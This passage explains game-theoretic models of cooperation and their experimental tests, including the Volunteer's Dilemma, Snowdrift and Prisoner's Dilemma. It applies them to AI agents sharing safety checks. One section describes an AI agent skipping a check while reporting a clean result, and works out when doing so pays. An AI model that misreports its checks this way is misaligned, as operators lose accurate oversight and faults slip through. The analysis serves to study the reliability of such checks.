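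Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, point out that the group loses in two ways. Sometimes nobody acts, and sometimes several agents do and all but one waste their effort. With ten agents and a cost ratio of 0.2, more than one agent acts about three times as often as nobody does. Together these losses leave each agent with an average of b − c, exactly what it could have guaranteed by acting. The game theorist John Harsanyi concluded that a rational player should therefore volunteer, but if everyone did, each agent would gain by stopping while the others continued.

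Agents are more willing to act when the cost is split among those who do. Weesie and Franzen show that cost sharing makes the task more likely to get done at every group size, although the likelihood still falls as the group grows. At a cost ratio of 0.2, their formula for very large groups gives a 7 per cent chance that nobody acts, compared with 20 per cent when each volunteer bears the full cost. Two agents can't share the cost in this way if each runs a complete check in parallel.

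Diekmann's game assumes that a single volunteer always succeeds, whereas a check in the fault-detection example catches the fault only 80 per cent of the time. When agents don't all check for certain, the same derivation works with b replaced by 80, the average value of the first check. It then gives the chance that the fault goes through, either because nobody checked or because every check missed it. For independent checks costing 50 points each, that chance is (50/80)^(n/(n−1)), or 39 per cent with two agents, 56 per cent with five and 59 per cent with ten.

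### Total, best and weakest effort

Agents can also vary in how thoroughly they check. Economists classify such tasks by whether the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the largest effort alone, or on the smallest. Hirshleifer (1983) introduced this distinction in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, and Varian applied it to the reliability of computer systems.

Suppose a system works with probability 1 − e⁻ᶠ, where F is the agents' combined effort. A working system is worth 100 points to each agent, and each unit of effort reduces the payoff of the agent making it by 10 points. Under total effort, an agent that considers only its own payoff stops when another unit would bring it less than 10 points, which happens at a reliability of 90 per cent. More effort would still benefit the group as a whole, because every agent gains from the added reliability.

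| What counts | Example | Reliability at equilibrium | Best for two agents | Best for ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Hours of testing, each likely to turn up something new | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Best effort | Audits of which only the most thorough matters | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Weakest effort | Agents that each guard a password to the same system | Anything up to 90% | 90% | 90% |

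Varian found that when reliability depends on the total effort of identical agents, adding agents leaves reliability unchanged but raises the level that would be best for the group. When reliability depends on the weakest effort, the best equilibrium reaches the level that is best for the group, because each agent's effort is useless without everyone else's. But there are also worse equilibria, including one where nobody makes any effort, because there is no point in guarding one password more carefully than the others. This is a version of the Assurance game in which agents choose how much effort to make.

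Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall short of the ideal least under weakest effort, more under total effort, and most under best effort. Varian's model shows no difference between total and best effort, because one agent does all the work in both cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported Hirshleifer's ranking. Correlated errors make a safety check more like a best-effort task. If the less thorough agent finds only faults that the more thorough one would also have found, its work adds nothing.

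Under total effort, when agents differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the rest rely on it. That agent may not be the best one for the job. For example, a payment company might test a shared package because it has the most to lose, even if another user could run the tests at lower cost. Under weakest effort, the agent with the lowest ratio sets the limit for everyone. Varian shows that when members value the system equally but have different costs, reliability tends to rise with group size under total effort, because a new member may have the lowest cost yet, and to fall under weakest effort, because a new member may have the highest.

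The group in the table always catches 90 per cent of faults, but each agent misses more as the group grows. If two agents share the effort equally, each misses 32 per cent of faults; if ten share it, each misses 79 per cent. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived the general rule for monitors who each choose how carefully to watch. Every monitor becomes less careful as the team grows. Whether the system also fails more often depends on how quickly extra vigilance becomes easier as a monitor relaxes. A larger team makes the system safer if a 1 per cent rise in a monitor's chance of missing an error reduces the effort needed for a small gain in vigilance by more than 1 per cent, and less safe if the reduction is smaller. In the example the reduction is exactly 1 per cent, so the group's miss rate stays at 10 per cent whatever its size.

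Ginzburg found a similar boundary in a model of voters who search for a fact and share it with their contacts. More connections help voters learn facts that usually turn up early in a search, but make them less likely to learn facts that take a long time to find. For software, this would mean that adding agents helps find faults that a quick scan reveals, but makes it less likely that anyone finds faults that require long study.

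Cheng's model formalises an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who asked whether more guards at nuclear sites might produce less security. Sagan gave three reasons: guards can fail for a common cause, they can leave the work to one another, and the organisation can take greater risks because it feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew, and the results supported two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same caution applies to adding AI monitors, because nobody has measured where real checks fall relative to Cheng's boundary.

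### When a skipped check looks like a clean result

Varian found that in weakest-effort tasks, two agents reach the best equilibrium if one acts first and the other can see its effort. The second agent will match that effort up to its own limit, so the first has no reason to hold back. With safety checks, the second agent often can't see the first's effort, because an agent that skipped a check can send the same clean report as one that ran it and found nothing.

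Suppose one release in ten contains a fault and catching it is worth 1,000 points to each agent, so that a first check is still worth 80 points on average and a second 16. An agent that always checks reports a clean result for 92 per cent of releases, because 90 per cent have no fault and it misses the fault in another 2 per cent, while an agent that never checks reports a clean result every time. B would have to see 28 clean reports in a row before the chance of an agent that always checks producing them fell below one in ten. If only one release in a hundred contained a fault, B would have to see 287.

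Faults discovered later provide better evidence of whether an agent runs its checks, but only after the damage is done. An agent that checks gives a clean report on 20 per cent of faulty releases, while one that never checks gives a clean report on all of them. A missed fault is therefore five times as likely if the agent is skipping its checks. A single missed fault still proves little about an agent that others had good reason to trust.

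A false report can do more harm than an open refusal. Suppose agents A and B share a safety check, and an agent loses 50 points for running it. If A says it won't run the check, B's best response is to run it, and B catches 80 per cent of the faults. If A skips the check but reports a clean result, B doesn't run it either, and they catch none. An operator that counts reports would also record a completion rate of 100 per cent.

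Whether A has a reason to skip the check depends on its payoffs. If the check costs 50 points and A knows that B is relying on it, skipping saves A 50 points but loses it 80, so A does better to check. A can do better by skipping in three situations. The first is when the check costs more than it brings A, as it does at 90 points. The second is when A's target counts finished tasks and ignores faults, so skipping loses it nothing. The third is when A expects B to check as well. At a cost of 18, skipping then saves A 18 points and loses it only 16. B can reason in the same way about A, and if both skip the check, the release gets two clean reports even though neither agent checked it.

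More than one agent may be responsible for a failure, even when the record of who did what is complete. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. In a Volunteer's Dilemma where nobody acts, every agent meets that definition. Naumov and Tao prove that when two agents make a decision by acting in turn, only a procedure that lets one of them decide alone can rule out shared responsibility. The proof assumes that each agent sees the other's earlier moves. If a skipped check looks like a clean result, an operator investigating a missed fault must also work out whether an agent didn't check or checked and missed the fault.

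## What repetition changes in each game

An agent that meets its partner only once has nothing to fear from defecting. If the two will meet again, the partner can respond in later rounds, and what the agent loses then may outweigh what it gained. How well this works depends on the game. The tables compared here are ones that Kümmerli and colleagues used in their experiment with people:

| | T | R | S | P |
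|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 400 | 300 | −100 | 0 |
| **Snowdrift game** | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

In both games, an agent gains 100 points by defecting against a partner that cooperates, but the games differ in how the partner can respond.

### Retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation: an agent cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects in every later round. Let δ be the continuation probability. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, so an agent that gets x points in every round expects x/(1 − δ) in total. Against a partner that retaliates permanently, an agent can expect:

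- from always cooperating: R/(1 − δ)
- from defecting: T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold continuation probability is 100/400, or 0.25. A game with that probability lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so even a short relationship can be enough to sustain cooperation. When cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, the threshold is c/b. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) give the same minimum for stable cooperation in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*. The threat is believable because mutual defection is an equilibrium.

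The calculation assumes that the agents don't know which round will be the last. If they did, both would defect in that round, because neither could be punished afterward. Cooperating in the round before would then gain them no future cooperation, so they would defect then too, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

It also assumes that each agent notices every defection, which is doubtful when a skipped check looks like a check that found no problems. If an agent notices only one skipped check in ten, its partner still gains 100 points by skipping but has only a one-in-ten chance of losing 300 points in every later round. This raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.77.

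Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not assured, because always defecting is also an equilibrium for two agents at any continuation probability. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied group size while holding the threshold constant. Cooperation still fell as groups grew.

### What one mistake does

Under permanent retaliation, a pair never cooperates again if one agent fails to run a check, even because its connection dropped. Three well-known strategies respond to a defection without ending cooperation for good.

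An agent playing Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-Tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments against some much more complex strategies. Doebeli and Hauert repeat the usual explanation for its success, which is that it never defects first, retaliates at once and forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it starts to deter defection at the same threshold as permanent retaliation. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gains 100 points now and loses 400 in the next round, when it gets −100 instead of 300.

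Generous Tit-for-Tat is the same as Tit-for-Tat, except that it sometimes cooperates after a defection. In one simulation, the version that prevailed retaliated two times out of three. An agent that forgives too often can be exploited, and Glynatsi and colleagues put the limit at a forgiveness probability of 1 − c/(δb). With the payoffs in this table, an agent can forgive up to half of all defections if δ is 0.5, and up to three quarters if the game is very long.

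Under Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", an agent repeats its last move if that brought T or R and switches if it brought P or S. The next table shows what happens when both agents use the same strategy and A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | Both play Tit-for-Tat | Both play Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 2 | Only B cooperates | Only B cooperates |
| 3 | Only A cooperates | Both defect |
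| 4 | Only B cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 5 | Only A cooperates | Both cooperate |

With Tit-for-Tat, the agents take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. Each averages 150 points instead of 300. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the errors are. With the generous version, the agents retaliate in turn until one forgives. If each forgives a third of the time, this takes two acts of retaliation on average.

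Pavlov repairs the mistake after a single round of mutual defection. In round 2, A gets 400 and keeps defecting, while B gets −100 and switches to defecting. Both then get 0, so both switch back to cooperating. Against a partner that always defects, however, an agent playing Pavlov cooperates every other round and loses 100 points each time, whereas one playing Tit-for-Tat loses 100 points only once.

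### Punishment in the Snowdrift game

In the Snowdrift game, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, so the threat to stop working permanently has a different effect. Suppose A stays idle while B works, and B responds by refusing to work again. If A stays idle too, both get 0. B could get 100 points by working alone, so it has a reason to abandon the punishment. But A could also get 100 points by working alone. If B's refusal is convincing, A will do the work, and B will get 300 points in every later round.

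The harshest stable punishment is therefore to make the agent that deviated do all the later work. It can't be left with less than S per round, because it can always get S by working. Replacing P with S in the earlier calculation gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

With these payoffs the threshold is 100/200, or 0.5, twice that of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation requires a longer relationship here, even though the conflict is milder, because a deviator still gets 100 points per round while being punished.

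This formula gives a threshold below one half exactly when 2R is greater than T + S, that is, when the pair earns more with two workers than with one. So if joint work is best for the pair, a game that lasts two rounds on average is long enough to sustain it. When two workers split the cost, 2R equals T + S and the threshold is one half at any cost, because a lower cost reduces the temptation and the punishment by the same proportion. When each check has its own fixed cost, the threshold depends on that cost. In the earlier example of a release that contains a fault, it is 0.11 if a check costs 18 points and 0.68 if it costs 50.

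The agents must also agree on who deviated. B gains 100 points per round by punishing A, so B benefits from accusing A whether or not A did anything wrong. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no such motive, because it would lose the 300 points per round it gets from cooperation if it made a false accusation. If the agents can't settle who is to blame, they may fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which gives each of them 150 points per round. This punishment is weaker, so sustaining joint work requires a continuation probability of at least two thirds.

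The familiar strategies also perform differently. An agent that defects once against Tit-for-Tat and then cooperates gains 100 points in that round and loses 100 in the next. Because the next round may not take place, the expected gain is always larger than the expected loss, and forgiving some defections makes defecting more attractive. Pavlov does deter defection, because a defection leads to a round in which both agents get 0.

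| Response to a defection | Continuation probability needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma | In the Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect from then on | 0.25 | Not stable |
| The deviator does all later work | Not stable | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.25 | No value below 1 is enough |
| Pavlov | 0.33 | 0.5 |

But a mistake under Tit-for-Tat also does less damage in the Snowdrift game. After the mistake, the agents take turns working, so each gets 300 points in one round and 100 in the next. That averages 200, the same as if both always worked. In the first example in which A and B shared a check, where T is 5, R is 3 and S is 2, the mistake would even raise their average from 3 points to 3.5.

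### Taking turns

Two agents that take turns working in a Snowdrift game need no threats, because a round in which exactly one of them works is already an equilibrium. Turn-taking therefore holds at any continuation probability, and even when the agents know which round is the last.

The difficulty is agreeing on who works first. That agent gets the worse payoff first, and the game might end before its turn to be idle. The disadvantage is proportionally smaller in longer games. If δ is 0.5, the agent that starts by working expects 333 points in total and the other expects 467. If δ is 0.99, they expect about 19,950 and 20,050.

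The payoffs don't require the roles to alternate either. It is also an equilibrium for A to stay idle in every round while B always works. B can try to force a change by going idle itself, but it loses 100 points in each round that both stay idle.

*Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) analyses a strategy that lets agents start taking turns without communicating. Each agent chooses at random whether to work until a round in which exactly one of them works. From then on, each does what the other did in the previous round. If either deviates, both go back to choosing at random. Lau and Mui prove that exactly one probability of working makes this strategy an equilibrium, and that in games such as Snowdrift this probability exists at any continuation probability. They assume that the pair earns more with one worker than with two, as in the original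 example.

For that example, with a continuation probability of 0.9, their formula gives each agent a 61 per cent chance of checking in each round until the turns begin. Reaching a round with exactly one worker takes 2.1 rounds on average, including that round. Each agent expects 33.6 points over the whole game, only slightly below the average of 35 if they had settled the order in advance, even though nobody checks in 15 per cent of the opening rounds.

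Lau and Mui show that the start can take less time in the Snowdrift game when the two roles are more unequal, even though each agent might be expected to hold out for the better role. When the roles are nearly equal, both agents may work too often at first, and a stronger temptation to stay idle makes it more likely that only one works. The effect is small. In their example, the expected wait falls from 2.2 rounds to 2.0 as T rises from twice S to four times S, and then rises slightly.

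In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose turn it is to cooperate loses points by doing so, and it needs a reason to expect repayment. If it cooperates, it gets S now, T in the next round, and so on. If it defects and its partner retaliates permanently, it gets P in every round. Taking turns is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

In the table above, the threshold for taking turns is 0.25, no lower than the threshold for mutual cooperation, and taking turns earns each agent an average of only 150 points instead of 300. Agents that can sustain mutual cooperation would therefore do better to cooperate in every round.

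The comparison reverses when a second worker adds little. If the check in the original example costs 5.5 points, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.5. Having both agents check every release requires a continuation probability of at least 0.9, but taking turns requires only 0.1 and gives them more than four times as many points. Repetition can also sustain cooperation in the earlier case of trivial defection, in which a security check costs 10 points and brings each agent 8. If the agents take turns, each loses 2 points in one round and gains 8 in the next, so the arrangement is stable if the continuation probability is at least 0.25.

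### What evolves

These thresholds show which arrangements can last, but not whether agents will reach them. Evolutionary models, in which more successful strategies spread, address that question.

A continuation probability far above the threshold does not guarantee high cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.999. When the benefit of cooperating was three times its cost, the threshold was only 0.33, yet players cooperated just 52 per cent of the time. When the benefit was ten times the cost, they cooperated 98 per cent of the time. The simulations tended to cycle. Players using something close to Tit-for-Tat displaced defectors, then became more and more generous, because generosity did not lower their payoffs while everyone cooperated. Eventually they were generous enough for defectors to return. When players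 compared only the payoffs from their most recent round in deciding whom to imitate, cooperation was lower, at 37 per cent with the smaller benefit and 51 per cent with the larger.

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) reports a much better outcome in larger populations. With 1,000 players, and 1 in 100 trying a random new strategy at each update, the population reached the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma he tested. Many populations did not when there were 100 players and they tried new strategies less often. Nowak attributes the difference to variety, which slows the population's drift towards cooperating with everyone.

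Few models of the repeated Snowdrift game existed when Doebeli and Hauert reviewed the field in 2005. Those models suggested that repetition generally makes players more cooperative, and Pavlov could establish cooperation in both games, but Doebeli and Hauert called for more work. Later models have produced mixed results.

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved populations of 50 small neural networks in both games. In a single encounter, the equilibrium cooperation rate would have been zero in their Prisoner's Dilemma and 23 per cent in their Snowdrift game. Under repetition, cooperation rose above those levels and fell back in cycles. The networks evolved behaviour resembling Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and some cooperated at first and then switched to defecting. With larger networks, which could remember and compute more, average cooperation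 fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hardly changed in the Snowdrift game, while the swings became wider in both.

Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, studied how often players must know what kind of partner they face for Tit-for-Tat to succeed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of defectors can keep Tit-for-Tat out even when Tit-for-Tat would be stable once everyone used it. In a Snowdrift game with low costs, Tit-for-Tat can always establish itself, because a rare cooperator does well among defectors. But if players recognise their partners too seldom, the population remains a stable mixture of the two. Tit-for-Tat's only opponents in the model are players that always cooperate or always defect, so the model omits occasional defection, which is advantageous against Tit-for-Tat in the Snowdrift game.

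Other models allow players to take turns. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) considers strategies that depend only on the previous round. It proves that, when selection is strong, a widespread strategy can resist replacement only if its users always cooperate, always defect or alternate when they play each other. In Nowak's simulations, populations cooperated fully when that gave the highest payoff and alternated when alternating did. The alternating strategy closely resembles Lau and Mui's: players swap roles after a round in which only one worked and otherwise toss a coin.

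Nowak also found an obstacle, which he calls the "Hold-trap". Some populations whose players remembered only one round settled on strategies in which the same player keeps working for long stretches. These strategies earned less than swapping roles would have, but players that swapped could not then spread. Populations whose players remembered two rounds escaped the trap. His simulations suggest that the trap occurs only if S is greater than R, meaning that a worker does better alone than with help. That might be true of two agents that overwrite each other's changes to a file, but the usual definition of the Snowdrift game excludes it.

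### When repetition lowers the cooperation rate

Repetition can help a group without making its members work more often. In a two-player Volunteer's Dilemma where each volunteer pays the full cost, R and S are both b − c, so the Snowdrift threshold (T − R)/(T − S) is 1. No threat can then keep both agents working, because an agent that works in every round already gets what it would get under the harshest stable punishment.

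Agents can still take turns, which lowers the cooperation rate but raises the completion rate. The next table compares turn-taking with the mixed equilibrium of a single encounter when volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit.

| | Cooperation rate | Completion rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents, one encounter** | 80% | 96% | 0.8b |
| **Two agents taking turns** | 50% | 100% | 0.9b |
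| **Ten agents, one encounter** | 16% | 83% | 0.8b |
| **Ten agents taking turns** | 10% | 100% | 0.98b |

Kloosterman and Mago (2023) report in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* that taking turns was also the dominant pattern when people played the two-player game with equal costs.

*On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that threats can work again if volunteers split the cost equally. The threat of permanent retaliation can then sustain any number of volunteers, as long as the probability of another round is high enough. The minimum probability is zero for one volunteer, highest for two, and falls with each additional volunteer. It also falls as the group grows.

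A simple version of the calculation shows why volunteering is hardest to sustain with two volunteers. With k volunteers, each bears c/k. If k is at least two, one of them can stop and save that amount, and the task still gets done. If the group then makes the deviator do all later work alone, the deviator bears c in every later round. Continuing to volunteer is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/k, which is one half with two volunteers and one tenth with ten. A single volunteer gains nothing by stopping, because nobody else would do the work.

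Amir and colleagues conclude that having everyone volunteer is the best arrangement, judged by efficiency, fairness and how easily the group can sustain it. However, its advantage over taking turns is narrow. In a group of n agents, both arrangements complete the task in every round and give each agent an average payoff of b − c/n. When everyone volunteers, payoffs are also equal within each round, but the arrangement depends on a threat that taking turns doesn't need.

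## Experiments with people

Theory doesn't settle whether two people in a repeated Snowdrift game will take turns, share the work every time, leave it all to one of them or fail to coordinate. Kümmerli and colleagues had 96 students at the University of Lausanne play either this game or the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 24 pairs in each.

The students sat apart and didn't know who their partners were. In each round they held up a card marked C or D and then received their payoff in Monopoly money. The experimenters told them the game could end after any round, but stopped every game after 12 rounds. The four highest scorers in each game won 40, 30, 20 and 10 Swiss francs.

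| | b | c | T | R | S | P | Cooperation predicted for one encounter | Cooperation observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 400 | 100 | 400 | 300 | −100 | 0 | 0% | 29% |
| **Snowdrift game** | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 48% |

The students cooperated significantly more in the Snowdrift game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, they cooperated more than predicted for a single encounter only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both games cooperation was highest in the first round and then stayed fairly steady. Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that repetition maintains cooperation in the Snowdrift game without increasing it. But nobody in the experiment played a single encounter, so the comparison is with the predicted equilibrium, not with how these students would have played if they had met only once.

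### How often the work got done

Kümmerli and colleagues report how often students cooperated, but not how often the task got done. Their published payoffs are enough to calculate that rate.

In the Snowdrift game, a pair earns 400 points in any round where at least one player works and nothing if both stay idle. Players would therefore average 2,400 points over 12 rounds if the task got done every time. The 19 women averaged 1,737 points and the 29 men 1,745, for an overall average of 1,742 among the 48 players. That is 73 per cent of 2,400, so the task got done in about 73 per cent of rounds.

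Two players who each worked 48 per cent of the time, without any regard to each other, would have completed 1 − 0.52² of the rounds, which is also 73 per cent. The cooperation and completion rates together determine how often both players worked, so the whole pattern can be compared with chance:

| | Both work | One works | Nobody works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculated from the published results** | 23% | 49% | 27% |
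| **Independent choices at 48%** | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| **Never both at once, at 48%** | 0% | 96% | 4% |

If the students had taken turns, the same amount of work would have covered almost every round. These averages show no sign that they did. But some pairs may have alternated while others tended to work and rest at the same time, since the two patterns would cancel out in the averages.

Under these payoffs, the students also had little reason to prefer turn-taking to joint work, since both earn each player an average of 200 points per round. Either would have prevented the rounds in which nobody worked. The students lost 27 per cent of what they could have earned because of those rounds.

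In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each act of cooperation takes 100 points from one player and gives 400 to the other, so it adds 300 to the pair's total whatever the partner does. If both players had always cooperated, each would have earned 3,600 points. The actual average was about 1,043, or 29 per cent of that. This percentage has to equal the cooperation rate, so it provides no information about coordination. The match does confirm that the published payoffs exclude the 800 units of play money each student started with.

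The cooperation rate is 1.7 times as high in the Snowdrift game as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the share of work that gets done is 2.5 times as high. Suppose agents A and B behaved like these students. If each could check only the other's package, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 29 per cent of the packages would get checked. If they shared a package, as in the Snowdrift game, 73 per cent of releases would get checked by at least one of them.

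### Strategies and differences between players

To identify strategies, Kümmerli and colleagues looked at what players did after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates next, while a Pavlov player defects again. The researchers classified a player only if this situation had come up at least twice and the player had responded the same way at least two thirds of the time.

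| | Like Tit-for-Tat | Like Pavlov | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 7 | 15 | 26 |
| **Snowdrift game** | 12 | 17 | 19 |

The mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the games. In both, players of either recognised type scored higher than unclassified players. Kümmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies that do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma also do well in the Snowdrift game.

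The classification is too loose to support much of this. A player who always defected would count as Pavlovian if the partner cooperated often enough, and the players given that label returned to cooperation after mutual defection much less often than Pavlov requires. The comparison of scores is also skewed, because only players who had defected against a cooperating partner at least twice could receive either label, and that outcome has the highest payoff in the game.

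Women and men behaved differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Snowdrift game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men, and men cooperated more with women than with other men. Women averaged 1,441 points and men 783. Some social scientists had predicted the opposite, that women would be more cooperative only in games like Snowdrift, where the only reason to defect is greed, not fear of being exploited. However, each game had at most seven pairs of women, and earlier experiments hadn't found a consistent pattern. Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that there is no simple rule for how women and men differ in cooperation.

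### Limits of the comparison

With 24 pairs per game, the gap between 29 and 48 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the results come from one group of students and one table of payoffs per game. The stakes were also small. In each game, prizes totalled 100 francs, or about 2 francs per player, and 44 of the 48 players won nothing. A player who had fallen behind therefore lost nothing by taking risks, and partners were also rivals for the prizes. Kümmerli and colleagues acknowledge that paying everyone by score might have changed how often people cooperated, but they expect it would have affected both games similarly.

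The games also differed in b and c. The researchers chose values that made the four payoffs average 150 points in both games, which required a higher b and a lower c in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Using the same values in both would probably have widened the gap in cooperation. The predicted cooperation rate for a single Snowdrift encounter rises from 50 to 86 per cent with the Prisoner's Dilemma values, and the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 0.25 to 0.67 with the Snowdrift values.

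### Higher costs and fines

Measuring how people respond to the cost of the work requires more than one payoff table. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, varied the cost in a Snowdrift game for groups of five. They used the ratio r = c/(2b − c), which appears in the equilibrium formula, so the predicted share of workers is 1 − r. If b is 300, a cost of 100 gives an r of 0.2 and a cost of 267 gives 0.8. In the Lausanne experiment, r was 0.5.

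Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment in 16 sessions of 20 students at Wenzhou University. They paid each student in proportion to their score, about 10 US dollars on average. In each period, every student played against each of the other four members of their group. If both players in a pair worked, each earned 1 point. If only one worked, that player earned 1 − r and the idle player earned 1 + r.

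Cooperation and average payoffs both fell as r rose. At an r of 0.2, groups most often had three workers. At 0.8 they most often had one, and about a fifth had none. No student defected in every period at 0.1, but a quarter did at 0.9. The direction agrees with the theory, although a prediction of 80 per cent cooperation at 0.2 would mean four workers out of five, one more than the most common result.

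In other sessions, students who had worked could then pay 1 point to punish those who hadn't. If at least one student paid, every idle member of the group lost 2 or 4 points, depending on the session.

| Cost ratio r | Fine | Most common number of workers | Average payoff compared with no fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 3 of 5 | |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 of 5 | Lower |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 of 5 | Lower still |
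| 0.8 | None | 1 of 5 | |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 of 5 | Lower |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 of 5 | Higher |

When working took few points, the larger fine got no more people to work than the smaller one and only took more points from those who stayed idle. When working took many points, only the larger fine raised cooperation enough to make up for the points lost to fines. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend severe punishment only where cooperation isn't already likely, and mild punishment elsewhere. However, when working took few points, average payoffs were highest without fines.

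They suggest that small fines work partly for psychological reasons, but the payoffs alone can account for most of the pattern. If k of the other four members work, a player gains k − 4(1 − r) points by staying idle. When r is 0.2, this gain is at most 0.8 points, so a fine of 2 already outweighs it and doubling the fine changes nothing. When r is 0.8, the gain reaches 3.2 points if everyone else works. If punishment is certain, a fine of 4 can then keep all five members working, while a fine of 2 can keep only three.

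Punishment wasn't certain in the experiment, because someone had to pay for it. One punisher was enough to fine every idle member, so each worker had a reason to leave the punishing to another, which is itself a Volunteer's Dilemma. Przepiorka (2013) found that groups can sustain cooperation under this kind of punishment. When punishing cost some members less than others, groups tacitly left it to the member best placed to do it, which made punishment cheaper and more effective.

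### Larger groups of volunteers

Diekmann's equilibrium predicts that as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the group more often ends up with no volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested a range of group sizes in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*. They found that people did volunteer less often in larger groups, but contrary to the prediction, those groups ended up with no volunteer less often.

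Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random variation to the equilibrium, so that people don't always choose the option with the higher expected payoff. In a large group, even a small chance that each person will volunteer makes it likely that at least one will. They also found that some people were consistently more willing to volunteer than others.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, studied a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which people could also choose when to act. At the University of Copenhagen, 80 participants played either a victim or a bystander. The victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped. Helping cost the bystander 4 points. Each bystander chose how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had done so. Bystanders earned nothing from a rescue, so their only benefit was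 the value they placed on the victim's welfare.

The next table gives the results and the share of victims who would get help if each bystander decided independently. That last column is calculated from the share who would never help, and isn't in the paper.

| Bystanders | Bystanders who would help at once | Bystanders who would never help | Victims who got help | Victims helped if decisions are independent |
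|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% | 92% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

Most people in larger groups delayed helping, apparently hoping that somebody else would go first, but few gave up on helping altogether. Each bystander's willingness to help at some point dropped from 75 per cent when alone to 65 per cent in a group of four. It would have had to drop to 29 per cent for four bystanders to be no more reliable than one.

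Campos-Mercade attributes the difference from theory to variety among people. About 30 per cent of bystanders never helped, whatever the size of the group, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. In Diekmann's equilibrium everyone has the same motives, so a larger group has no such advantage. A group of AI agents may be closer to the theory than a group of people if the agents are copies of one model, because they would then all share any unwillingness to do the work.

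A lone bystander helped immediately in 61 per cent of cases, but when there were two or four bystanders, only 34 per cent of victims got immediate help. From about three seconds onwards, victims with more bystanders were more likely to have been helped. The results were the same when participants watched a clock and acted in real time, with 79 per cent of victims getting help when there was one bystander and 92 per cent when there were four.

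In much larger groups, people seem to stop adjusting to group size. In the experiment in *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), groups of between 3 and about 100 people played the game once. Volunteering didn't fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. Campos-Mercade mentions another experiment, with groups of up to 300, that also found little response to size. If individual willingness stays roughly constant, a large group is almost certain to have a volunteer, but it wastes a lot of effort. If a fifth of a group of 100 volunteer, 19 of the 20 volunteers bear the cost for nothing.

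### Repeated volunteering

In Kloosterman and Mago's repeated Volunteer's Dilemma, pairs with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering. Three players have more to arrange because they need a fixed order.

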